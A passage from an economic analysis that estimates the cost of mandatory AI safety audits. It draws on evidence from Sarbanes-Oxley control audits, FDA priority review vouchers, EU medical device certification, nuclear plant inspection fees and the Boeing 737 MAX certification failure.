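The best evidence on Section 404 itself comes from the $75 million threshold. Companies just above it had to comply from late 2004, while companies just below it could wait. Companies worth $74 million and $76 million are likely to be similar in most other ways and to face the same economy, so a difference that appears between the groups after 2004 is probably due to the rule. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) made this comparison. Because some companies had deliberately stayed below the threshold, Iliev used companies' size in 2002, before they knew where the threshold would be.

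Iliev found that the rule roughly doubled audit fees at companies near the threshold. It also made their reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended. On balance, compliance lowered the market value of these small companies. The study did not directly measure the effect on large companies, for which the fee is a much smaller share of value, and it covers the years when the expensive first standard applied. Chhaochharia and Grinstein's results fit the same pattern, in which a partly fixed cost outweighs the benefits at small companies but not at large ones.

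### What disclosed weaknesses do to the cost of equity

Shareholders might earn the fee back if the audit lowers the cost of equity, which is the cost of capital for shares alone. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) found that companies with control weaknesses had a higher cost of equity than others. After auditors confirmed a change in a company's controls, such as the repair of a previously disclosed weakness, its cost of equity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, according to the summary that Coates quotes.

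Changes of that size in the cost of equity affect a company's value far more than the audit fee does. A company that earns $20 million a year after tax, with no growth or debt, is worth $200 million at a cost of equity of 10 percent. GAO's median fee increase of $219,000, paid every year forever and deducted at a 25 percent tax rate, would lower that value by $1.6 million. If repairing a weakness lowered the cost of equity from 10.5 to 10 percent, the company's value would rise by $9.5 million, almost six times as much. A fall from 11.5 to 10 percent would add $26 million.

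But the audit caused this gain only if the weakness would otherwise have remained. Companies with weak controls also tend to be younger, more complex or in financial trouble, and investors demand a higher return from such companies anyway. Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007), in *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity*, found that the difference in the cost of equity almost disappeared once they accounted for such characteristics and for errors in analysts' forecasts. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues followed the same companies over time, which accounts for characteristics that stay fixed but not for a change of management that improves both the controls and the business in the same year.

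Share prices also react to weaknesses that no outside auditor has confirmed. *Market Reactions to the Disclosure of Internal Control Weaknesses* (Hammersley, Myers and Shakespeare, 2008) examines disclosures under Section 302, an earlier requirement that chief executives and finance chiefs report on their own controls. The reaction depended on how severe the weakness was, whether managers still called the controls effective, and how vaguely they described the problem. Investors were therefore pricing the weakness itself and what it implied about the accounts. An outside auditor can also find weaknesses that managers missed or hid, and make a clean report more believable.

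An example separates these effects. Suppose one company in four has a hidden weakness in its financial controls that makes its shares worth $90 instead of $100. Investors know the proportion but not which companies are affected, so they pay $97.50 per share for all of them. An audit then identifies the weak companies, which can repair their controls for $2 per share.

| Price per share | Sound company | Weak company | Average of all four |
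|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | $97.50 | $97.50 | $97.50 |
| After disclosure | $100 | $90 | $97.50 |
| After the repair | $100 | $98 | $99.50 |

Disclosure lowers the weak company's share price by 7.7 percent, which an event study would record as a large loss. Investors as a group lose nothing, because the sound companies gain the same amount in total. The benefit comes from the repair, which adds $2 to the average share, so the audit is worthwhile if it costs less than $2 per share. A fall in the share price after a bad report therefore shows that the report contained news, and shouldn't be read as a measure of the audit's cost.

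Auditors do not identify every company with weak controls. In a 2023 study that GAO reviewed, auditors had given adverse opinions on controls at only 34 percent of the companies that later had to correct their accounts, compared with about 6 percent of companies whose accounts proved reliable. If 2.5 percent of all companies have accounts that need correcting, an adverse opinion raises the chance that a company is one of them to about 13 percent, while a clean opinion lowers it only to 1.8 percent. Investors therefore have reason to react strongly to an adverse opinion but to pay little extra for shares in a company with a clean one.

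It is hard to tell whether the audit makes accounts more accurate. The SEC found that an average of 2.5 percent of small companies exempt from the audit had to make significant corrections each year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies that needed the audit and 1.5 percent of the largest. Newly listed exempt companies had the highest rate, 4 percent. The similar rates at small and mid-sized companies could mean that the audit does little, that small companies have simpler accounts, or that more of their errors go undiscovered because no one audits their controls.

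Coates says that many private companies buy the audit voluntarily to reassure lenders and investors. Two representatives of credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit would raise their confidence in a company's reports, but a third said it might make no difference to the rating. Voluntary audits show that the benefits can exceed the cost, but the companies that volunteer probably have the most to gain.

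One study of newly listed companies compared 312 that were exempt from the audit, and filed to list after the exemption began in 2012, with 757 similar companies that listed before. The exempt companies sold their shares at a larger discount to the price at which the shares then traded, which implies a higher cost of capital. The audit exemption may not explain the difference, because the same law also let these companies disclose less about executive pay and publish two years of audited accounts instead of three.

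### Lessons for AI audits

In the survey of Section 404 costs, auditors' fees made up 48 percent of the total. This supports the assumption, used in the low and middle estimates of the AI audit bill, that a company's own staff cost about as much as its auditors. The SEC's early underestimate suggests that first estimates of a new audit's cost can be far too low. If the low AI bill turned out to be $8 million instead of $1 million, Anthropic's value would fall by $60 million, or only 0.003 percent. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay 1.6 percent of it, which its investors would notice.

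Costs might then fall, as they did after 2007, but experience might not lower AI auditors' fees as quickly. When Congress added the control audit, accountants were already auditing company accounts and had agreed rules for them, professional licences and a century of experience. AI auditors still have no agreed standard, and they have to keep replacing their tests as models change.

Supervising the auditors would also cost more per company. By 2014 the PCAOB had more than 600 employees and a budget of $180 million a year, according to Coates and Srinivasan, and it could spread that cost over thousands of listed companies and their auditors. A body a tenth of that size to supervise AI auditors would cost $18 million a year. If ten developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $1.8 million, which is more than the low audit bill.

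The larger difference is what happens after a bad finding. A company with a material weakness can keep selling its products while it repairs its accounting software, so the Section 404 studies include almost no costs from delays. A weakness in an AI developer's safeguards may be a reason to hold back the model, and the accounting evidence doesn't help predict how often that would happen.

Investors also have a more direct interest in financial controls than in safety. False accounts lead shareholders to overpay for a company, so investors have good reason to demand a higher return when controls are weak. Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so a safety weakness should raise the cost of equity by less than its full danger would justify, unless investors expect it to lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a government shutdown. The changes of 0.5 to 1.5 points that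 followed changes in accounting controls are therefore not a forecast for AI companies.

Finally, accounting errors are common enough for researchers to identify failed audits. Several percent of companies correct their accounts in a typical year, and researchers can check whether the auditor had warned of a problem. AI catastrophes could be too rare for this kind of check. If a developer with poor safeguards has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, there is about a 37 percent chance that ten such developers would all go ten years without one. Investors could therefore see a decade of clean safety audits and still not know whether the auditors were any good.

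## Drug approval: the market price of a shorter review

The drug industry provides a price for delay, which the Sarbanes-Oxley studies do not. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and some pay about $200 million to get the agency's decision four months sooner. They buy the right to a faster review from other companies, in a market that Congress created in 2007.

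### How the FDA reviews a new drug

A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. The human trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. The company sends the results to the FDA, where doctors, statisticians and chemists check the analysis. Inspectors may also visit the factory. The agency then approves the drug or sends a letter listing what is wrong with the application.

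The FDA aims to complete a standard review in 10 months and a priority review in 6, according to its *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It has committed to meeting the priority target for 90 percent of applications. If the drug has a new active ingredient, these periods begin only when the FDA accepts the application for review, about two months after it arrives. A drug normally gets priority if it treats a serious condition and would significantly improve safety or effectiveness.

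The fee for a drug application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in the financial year that began in October 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The company also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask for a waiver for its first application. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, and the FDA credits them with helping speed up its reviews.

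### How a voucher works

A priority review voucher gives a drug the six-month target even if it offers no significant improvement. Two drugs are involved:

1. A company wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease or a rare childhood disease. The FDA gives it a voucher along with the approval.
2. The company uses the voucher for another of its drugs or sells it. The buyer may sell it again, any number of times.
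3. Whoever uses the voucher tells the FDA at least 90 days before applying and pays an extra fee, which was $1,962,472 in the 2026 financial year.
4. The FDA aims to decide on the second drug in 6 months instead of 10. It can still reject the drug.

Congress wanted to reward research on diseases whose patients are too poor or too few to make a drug profitable. Many of the companies that do this research are small and have no other drug that could use the faster review, so a voucher would be nearly worthless to them if they could not sell it. Rocket Pharmaceuticals, for example, sold one for $180 million in 2026, which helped fund the company into 2028, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*.

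The programme's legal status has changed several times. The tropical disease vouchers have no end date, but vouchers for medicines against threats such as smallpox ended in 2023. The authority to award vouchers for childhood diseases began to lapse in December 2024, and Congress restored it on 3 February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*. The law firm Spencer Fane says the FDA can now award them until 30 September 2029.

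In 2025 the FDA also started a pilot that awarded vouchers for much faster reviews of drugs that served national priorities. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the agency awarded 22 vouchers but none after its commissioner left in May 2026. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency has quietly shelved the pilot, though the health department says it continues. Companies could not sell these vouchers, so they had no market price.

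### What companies have paid

The first voucher sold for $67.5 million in 2014. Later that year the drug company Gilead paid $125 million for another, according to RAPS's *Gilead Makes Record Setting Purchase*. The highest price so far, $350 million, came in 2015. Ridley (2017) calculated in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* that the first four sales averaged $200 million. Prices then fell to around $100 million for several years as the FDA awarded more vouchers.

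Voucher prices rose again when the supply became uncertain. One voucher sold for $160 million in June 2025, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*. In January 2026, Jazz Pharmaceuticals disclosed a $200 million sale, the highest price in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M*.

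Scarcity may not fully explain the prices, because they stayed high after Congress renewed the programme. A voucher sold for $205 million that same month (Fierce Pharma, *Fortress sells FDA voucher for $205M after Zycubo approval last month*). In June another sold for $195 million (RTTNews, *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*), and in the autumn Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $190 million. On 10 November BioNTech said it would pay $205 million to speed up the review of a cancer drug (trend.at, *BioNTech investiert 205 Mio. Dollar für PRV*, 2026). Supply may still be catching up, since the first award to a drug approved during the lapse came only in March (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program*, 2026). Drug companies may also have more valuable products to speed through review than they did in 2019.

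Some reported voucher prices are not market prices. Novartis paid only $21.1 million for one voucher, under terms it had agreed in 2019 as part of a larger deal, Pharmaceutical Technology reported.

### The price of a month

BioNTech's voucher costs about $207 million, including the FDA's extra fee. If the drug is sure to be approved, the buyer pays $52 million for each of the four months of earlier sales, or $1.7 million a day. If the buyer thinks the drug has an 80 percent chance of approval, it expects only 3.2 months of earlier sales and pays $65 million for each.

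These figures reflect what a month is worth to the last company willing to buy a voucher, not to the average drug company. Suppose five companies would gain $500 million, $350 million, $250 million, $200 million and $100 million from a faster review, and three vouchers are for sale. The price will settle between $200 million and $250 million, because the third company will pay that much and the fourth won't. The first company would have paid at least twice the price, while the fifth would have paid at most half. If only two vouchers were for sale, the price would rise above $250 million, even though a faster review would be worth the same to each company as before.

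The price therefore reflects what a voucher is worth to the marginal buyer, which only just finds it worth buying. It is a minimum estimate of the gain to companies that buy and a maximum for those that could have bought but did not. *The Impact of the US Priority Review Voucher on Private-Sector Investment* similarly says that a company's benefit from using a voucher will probably differ from what it pays.

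The market also leaves out drugs that qualify for priority review without a voucher. In the 2024 financial year, 42 of the 76 applications in the FDA's two main categories of new drug got a priority review. Most of the 42 needed no voucher, so their makers didn't have to reveal how much a review four months shorter was worth to them. The voucher price also excludes the benefit to patients who get a good drug earlier and the harm if a hurried reviewer misses a danger.

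Ridley and Régnier (2016) estimated in *The Commercial Market For Priority Review Vouchers* that a third of a voucher's commercial value comes from taking market share from competitors. The rest comes from earning money sooner and from selling for longer before patents expire. If the same proportions hold today, about $70 million of the $205 million is business taken from rivals. A rule that delayed every company equally would not cause companies to lose that business to rivals.

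### Fees, trials and time

The table compares the price of a voucher with the other costs of getting a drug approved. The trial figure comes from Moore and colleagues (2018), *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*, and covers the large final trials of drugs approved in 2015 and 2016. The research figure comes from Wouters and colleagues (2020), *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, and includes the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

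| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| FDA's extra cost for a priority review | $2 million |
| Application fee | $4.6 million |
| One final-stage trial (median) | $19 million |
| Decision four months earlier, November 2026 | $205 million |
| All research for one approved drug (median) | $985 million |

The application fee is about 2 percent of what BioNTech agreed to pay to shorten a review by four months. Trials cost much more than the fee, but the FDA isn't responsible for all of that cost, because companies would run some trials anyway to persuade doctors and insurers. The trials' length may matter more than their price. For a drug as valuable as the marginal voucher buyer's, the delay from an extra year of trials would cost roughly $600 million.

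A priority review's extra cost to the FDA is a hundredth of the voucher price. The agency has never tracked the cost of these reviews separately, so it assumes that doing 10 months' work in 6 costs 10/6, or 1.67, times as much. Published research supports multipliers of up to 2.35, which would put the extra cost at about $3 million. Companies pay far more than that for a voucher because the law limits who can have a fast review. If the FDA could hire enough reviewers at that cost, it could save some companies far more than it spent. But it could not hire them immediately, and moving one drug forward may slow others down, according to Duke University's guide to the programme.

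An AI developer whose model must be assessed before release should likewise be willing to pay several times the usual fee for a faster answer, if qualified assessors are available.

### Too few assessors: medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, private assessors called notified bodies certify most medical devices that pose more than a minimal risk. National authorities license these assessors and manufacturers pay them, much as the FRONTIER Act proposes for AI. The EU tightened its rules in 2017, after a French company had spent years selling breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a notified body certified its quality controls.

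The new Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021. It required better clinical evidence and new certificates, even for devices that had been on sale for decades. The notified bodies also had to qualify again. Europe had about 80 of them in 2012, but fewer than 40 had qualified under the new rules by early 2023.

The notified bodies could not keep up with applications. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 21,000 old certificates would expire between then and May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by that date.

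In a 2022 survey by the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. More than half of the companies planned to cut their product range, by a third on average. The association was lobbying for more time, and some companies probably changed their plans after it succeeded. Still, doctors reported that manufacturers were giving up specialised products, including balloon catheters for newborns with heart defects.

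Such products are withdrawn first because their earnings may not cover the cost of a new certificate. Suppose a certificate costs €150,000, including the manufacturer's own work, and lasts five years. A device that earns €20,000 a year brings in €100,000 over that time, so the manufacturer withdraws it even if it is safe. A device that earns €2 million a year recovers the cost in a month. Likewise, requiring a thorough audit of every AI model could lead a developer to drop a specialised model with few customers but keep selling its main product.

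In March 2023 the EU extended the certification deadline for medical devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. This kept products on the market, but companies that had paid early for certificates had spent money that slower rivals could spend later. An investor who assumed in 2021 that the deadline would hold would have overestimated the cost of the rules. Investors in AI companies could make the same mistake if they assume the first audit deadlines will hold.

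The FRONTIER Act's exceptions for when assessors are unavailable would avoid part of this problem, because a shortage would more often reduce the number of assessments than delay model releases.

### Why an AI delay is different

A drug company whose approval comes four months late can still have years of protected sales ahead. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, which companies file long before approval, but American law restores some of the time lost to trials and review. Other protection starts only at approval, so a late approval delays it without shortening it. For a rare-disease drug, this protection lasts seven years, as *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers* explains.

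Suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year after tax for ten years. At a 10 percent cost of capital, those profits are worth $6.4 billion today. If a four-month delay postpones all ten years of profit, the company loses about $200 million, or 3 percent of that value. If the delay doesn't change the date the profits end, the company loses four months of profit, about $330 million or 5 percent. If a competitor will make an AI model obsolete a year from now, regardless of when the model goes on sale, the same delay eliminates a third of the model's profits.

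Drugs take time to reach their full sales. According to RAPS, drugs that had earned childhood disease vouchers brought in an average of $363 million in their first year and $850 million in their third, though the later average covers fewer drugs. A delayed drug can still reach full sales before generic copies arrive, whereas a delayed AI model may be obsolete before most customers have tried it.

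The voucher price is therefore a poor estimate of what a month costs an AI developer. On the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, a month's delay costs about $50 million if its rivals wait too and $1 billion if they take its customers. The first figure almost matches the voucher price, but only by coincidence, because Anthropic is a far larger business than a typical new drug.

Drug approval also raises what patients will pay for a drug that works, a benefit that an AI safety audit may lack. Patients and doctors can't easily tell whether a drug works, because many people recover without treatment and others die despite it. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and a patient would pay $1,000 for one that does and nothing for one that doesn't. Without a trustworthy test, the patient would pay at most $500 for any of them. Approval raises that to $1,000 for a drug that works, and the higher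 price can repay its maker for much of the cost of the trials.

Customers can judge an AI model's usefulness more easily, for example by giving it a week's programming work. They can't judge its catastrophic risk that way, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a clean audit gives an ordinary customer little reason to pay more. Governments and banks might pay more if they fear being blamed for using an unsafe model. If a bank that spends $100 million a year on AI paid 2 percent extra for an audited model, that one customer would cover a $2 million audit.

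## Nuclear reactors and the Boeing 737 MAX: strict and delegated inspection

A drug company deals with its reviewers mostly before it sells anything, whereas an American nuclear plant has government inspectors on site for as long as it runs and pays for them by the hour. Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that safety rules made too expensive, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example of oversight that was too lax. Boeing did much of the airliner's safety checking on the regulator's behalf.

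### Resident inspectors and their price

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978, and each plant has at least two. The NRC says these resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns. They may stay at one plant for up to seven years, and the agency discourages them from socialising with the plant's staff. They are the closest working model for the embedded evaluators that California's Assure Act would place inside AI developers.

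Federal rules require a nuclear plant to pay for every hour that a resident inspector is on duty there (eCFR, *§ 170.12 Payment of fees*). The hourly rate is $337, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency expects 1,481 hours of direct work a year from each employee, so two inspectors cost a plant about $1 million a year. The actual bill is probably higher, because the 1,481 hours exclude training and administration. Overhead makes up more than half of the rate, and Congress has excused developers of advanced reactors from it, so they pay $154 an hour.

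Each reactor also pays a yearly fee of $5.9 million, including a charge for spent fuel and decommissioning. The fee covers work the agency can't bill to a single plant, such as research. A site with one reactor therefore pays about $6.9 million a year before any special inspections or licence reviews. If the reactor sells 8 million megawatt-hours at $40 each, that is about 2 percent of its revenue. The same sum would be 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue and 1.4 percent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold.

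The NRC budgeted $682 million for operating power reactors in 2026, a cost it could spread over 95 reactors. If ten AI developers split the same budget, each would pay $68 million, not far below the highest audit bill estimated earlier.

Cutting staff does not reduce these charges in proportion. The NRC lost a net total of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. Its hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in 2026, mainly because overhead was spread over fewer employees.

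### Why reactors became expensive to build

Inspectors' fees are tiny compared with the cost of building a plant. The newest American reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were first estimated at $14 billion and ended up costing more than $30 billion. Two resident inspectors would have cost about $10 million over a decade. The work of complying with safety rules could still have caused much of the overrun.

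*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses five decades of American data to study why nuclear plants went over budget. It first compares construction costs, excluding interest, at 107 plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of building a unit of new capacity more than doubled. For three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest, although engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders learn from repetition.

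They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and compared the costs in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor's design had stayed the same.

To identify causes more precisely, they modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. In simplified form, the direct cost of each material is

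cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour).

The containment building's dimensions didn't change from 1976 to 1987, but by the end of that period workers were installing 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. Most of the cost increase came later, when Westinghouse adopted a design with a steel shell five times as thick. The change was partly meant to improve safety, because air flowing between the steel and the concrete can cool the reactor without an operator's help.

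Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the rise in the direct cost of a nuclear plant's containment building between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction. That building's direct cost was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so the estimate doesn't show that safety rules caused 30 percent of the rise in the cost of whole plants. The estimate also depends on judgement. Productivity figures don't record why a worker was waiting, so the researchers used documents and their knowledge of engineering to divide the slowdown among several causes.

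Still, an inspector can cost a builder much more than the NRC's hourly rate. If 100 workers earning $80 an hour wait an hour while an inspector checks a weld, the builder loses $8,000 in wages and pays the NRC $337.

People who blame regulation for most of the increase can point to the plunge in productivity at nuclear sites between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island. Over the whole period, productivity at these sites fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry generally. A government cost database from 1988 lists as causes the spread of new rules, repeated design changes to meet them, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low morale that followed. If that is right, regulation also caused some of the losses that Eash-Gates and colleagues count separately as worsening worker performance.

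Other evidence points to poor management. In a survey at six plants, workers blamed missing tools and materials for 27 percent of their unproductive time. Japan, which also regulates reactor safety, kept construction costs roughly stable from 1980 to 2011. MIT News, published by the researchers' own university, describes safety rules as only one of numerous factors. Regulation probably caused more of the cost increase than the study estimated for direct interference, but no one has measured its share for a whole plant.

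### Rules that change during construction

A builder can plan for a strict rule that it knows in advance. If regulators impose the rule during construction, the builder may have to tear out finished work, and it pays interest on a plant that isn't earning anything yet. Interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 percent for those begun a decade earlier.

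Suppose a company spends $6 billion on a plant in equal yearly amounts and pays 10 percent interest. If construction takes six years, the plant has cost $7.7 billion by the time it opens. If it takes 12 years, the plant has cost $10.7 billion, even though the company has bought no extra steel or labour.

AI developers could face similar costs. If a developer spent $1 billion training a model and a new requirement forced it to repeat a fifth of the work, the change would cost $200 million, enough to pay two resident inspectors for 200 years. Congress could avoid much of this cost by letting developers finish any model already in training under the old requirements. This protection would matter under the FRONTIER Act because the Commerce Department would review its minimum requirements every year.

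As a partial safeguard, the NRC has generally had to show since the 1980s that a new requirement for an existing plant would improve safety enough to justify the cost. In September 2026, it proposed changing how it sets such requirements as part of a broad rewrite of its reactor rules, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

President Donald Trump ordered that rewrite in May 2025. By January 2026 the NRC was working on more than two dozen new rules under the order, Power Magazine reported. Most should make compliance cheaper, but a company that starts building a reactor now can't be sure which rules will apply when the reactor opens.

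### Cutting inspection hours

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners also voted to cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The staff had proposed cutting them from 2,018 to 1,245 a year at a typical plant, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). At $337 an hour, that saves about $260,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of revenue for a site with two reactors like the one described above. The plant's own staff will also spend less time with inspectors.

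The commissioners went further than their staff on engineering inspections, choosing one every three years instead of the smaller annual inspection the staff wanted, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Existing plants will keep their two resident inspectors, though the next generation of reactors may not have any.

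The case for the cuts rests on the industry's record. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) notes that events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. But these figures can't show that plants need less inspection, because inspection may be one reason for the improvement. "We have found stuff the plants did not find," an NRC employee told CNN, in a story KEYT carried.

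King also reports that over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings about how plants identify and correct their own problems. Only 12 rated above the lowest level of significance, and none of those came from the large team inspection held every two years. Inspectors were more likely to find serious problems in their daily work or when they followed up particular issues. This is some evidence for embedded evaluators over a yearly audit, though people who are on site all year also have more time to find problems.

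### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of these employees. The arrangement saves time and uses the knowledge of the engineers who designed the aircraft. But Boeing paid these employees, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists such conflicts of interest among the five main causes congressional investigators identified.

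The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make its nose pitch up too far in some situations. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A single faulty sensor could therefore send a plane towards the ground when nothing else was wrong with it.

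The FAA's reviewers missed the danger partly because the design changed. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS would move the tail's stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at low speeds, but key FAA officials didn't learn how much more powerful it had become. Boeing also assumed that pilots would correct a mistaken activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An AI auditor could similarly miss a danger if a developer gave a model more powerful tools after the auditor had approved it.

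On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the MCAS software on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop the movement. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later and kept it grounded for about 20 months, until 18 November 2020.

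Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in a report written by its Democratic staff, took this as evidence that the regulations themselves were flawed. An auditor who checked only for compliance might therefore have passed the MAX, but a competent adequacy assessment should have questioned its reliance on one sensor. Access to information also mattered. The Justice Department later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, because two Boeing pilots had misled the officials who decided on pilot training.

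### What Boeing lost and what it had tried to save

By late 2020 Boeing put the direct cost of the grounding at about $20 billion, including $8.6 billion in compensation to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and $5 billion for disruption at its factories. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the criminal charge. Most of that was airline compensation that Boeing had already counted, so the new costs were $500 million for the victims' families and a $244 million fine. Boeing paid another $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. It also settled most of the families' lawsuits, usually for undisclosed sums.

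By the published figures, Boeing lost far more from failing its customers than from compensating the families of the 346 people who died. An AI developer might likewise lose more from having its model withdrawn than from compensating the people it harmed.

Boeing was worth about $239 billion on the last trading day before the second crash. Over the next two trading days it lost $27 billion, or 11 percent, while the wider market rose almost 2 percent. Assuming Boeing's shares normally moved one for one with the market, their abnormal return was about –13 percent. By the end of 2019, before the pandemic, the company's value had fallen to about $183 billion. If the shares had kept pace with the market, it would have been about $280 billion. Other news also affected Boeing that year, so the crashes may not explain the whole gap of nearly $100 billion.

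Investors did not expect any of this after the first crash. Boeing's shares fell about 7 percent on the day of that crash but reached a record high on 1 March 2019, nine days before the second. By then newspapers had reported on MCAS and its reliance on one sensor.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator training takes airlines time and money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required simulator training. Boeing was also in a hurry because Airbus had already launched a more efficient version of its competing jet. The table compares rough upper estimates of what more training and a longer review would have cost with the losses that followed.

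| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training discount on Southwest's first 150 planes | $0.15 billion |
| Same discount on all 5,000 or so MAX planes ordered | $5 billion |
| Six-month delay, at the monthly cost of the grounding | $6 billion |
| Direct cost of the grounding | $20 billion |
| Value lost relative to the market by the end of 2019 | Nearly $100 billion |

The figure for the delay is probably much too high, because Boeing would not have had to compensate airlines for hundreds of idle planes and could have kept selling the older 737. Even with that figure, the general discount and the delay together come to $11 billion, little more than half the direct cost of the grounding.

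The choice looks easier in hindsight than it would have in advance. If Boeing had considered only the $20 billion, spending $11 billion to avoid the grounding would have made sense only if it lowered the probability of a grounding by at least 55 percentage points. But suppose that making MCAS compare both sensors would have cost $100 million. That change would have paid for itself if it lowered the probability by half a percentage point. An independent assessor is most valuable to shareholders when it finds a cheap repair like this before the product goes on sale.

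### Why neither case gives the odds of an AI accident

The nuclear case shows how expensive it can be to meet strict and changing standards, and the Boeing case shows how much a company can lose when independent checks are weak. Neither case shows how likely an accident is with or without such checks. The construction data don't include the accidents that the rules may have prevented. No American reactor has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, but we can't tell from this how much inspectors contributed.

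The 737 MAX is a famous example of delegated inspection because it crashed. Estimating how often delegated checks fail would require counting all the aircraft that manufacturers helped to certify, most of which never had a comparable failure.

Accident forecasts can mislead even in aviation, where engineers have records of millions of flights. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over roughly 45 years, or one every three years. It let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first, when the fleet was less than a tenth of its expected size. AI developers have no comparable accident record and replace their models every few months, so their estimates of a yearly probability p have to rely mainly on tests and judgement.

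The MAX is more useful for estimating L, the share of a company's value that a disaster would destroy. Boeing's shortfall at the end of 2019 was about 35 percent, close to the 30 percent assumed for the hypothetical developer. But Boeing also sold other aircraft and weapons, and airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, which had a waiting list of several years. Many of an AI developer's customers could switch to a rival within days, so its L could be higher.

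## Bank stress tests and pollution audits: when outside findings are believed

An outside audit can lower a company's cost of capital only if investors learn something new from its findings and believe them. American bank stress tests show how much investors learn when examiners publish what they find. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how choosing and paying auditors differently affects whether their reports are true.

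### How supervisors test a bank

The Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, calculates every year whether each of them would have enough capital left after a severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

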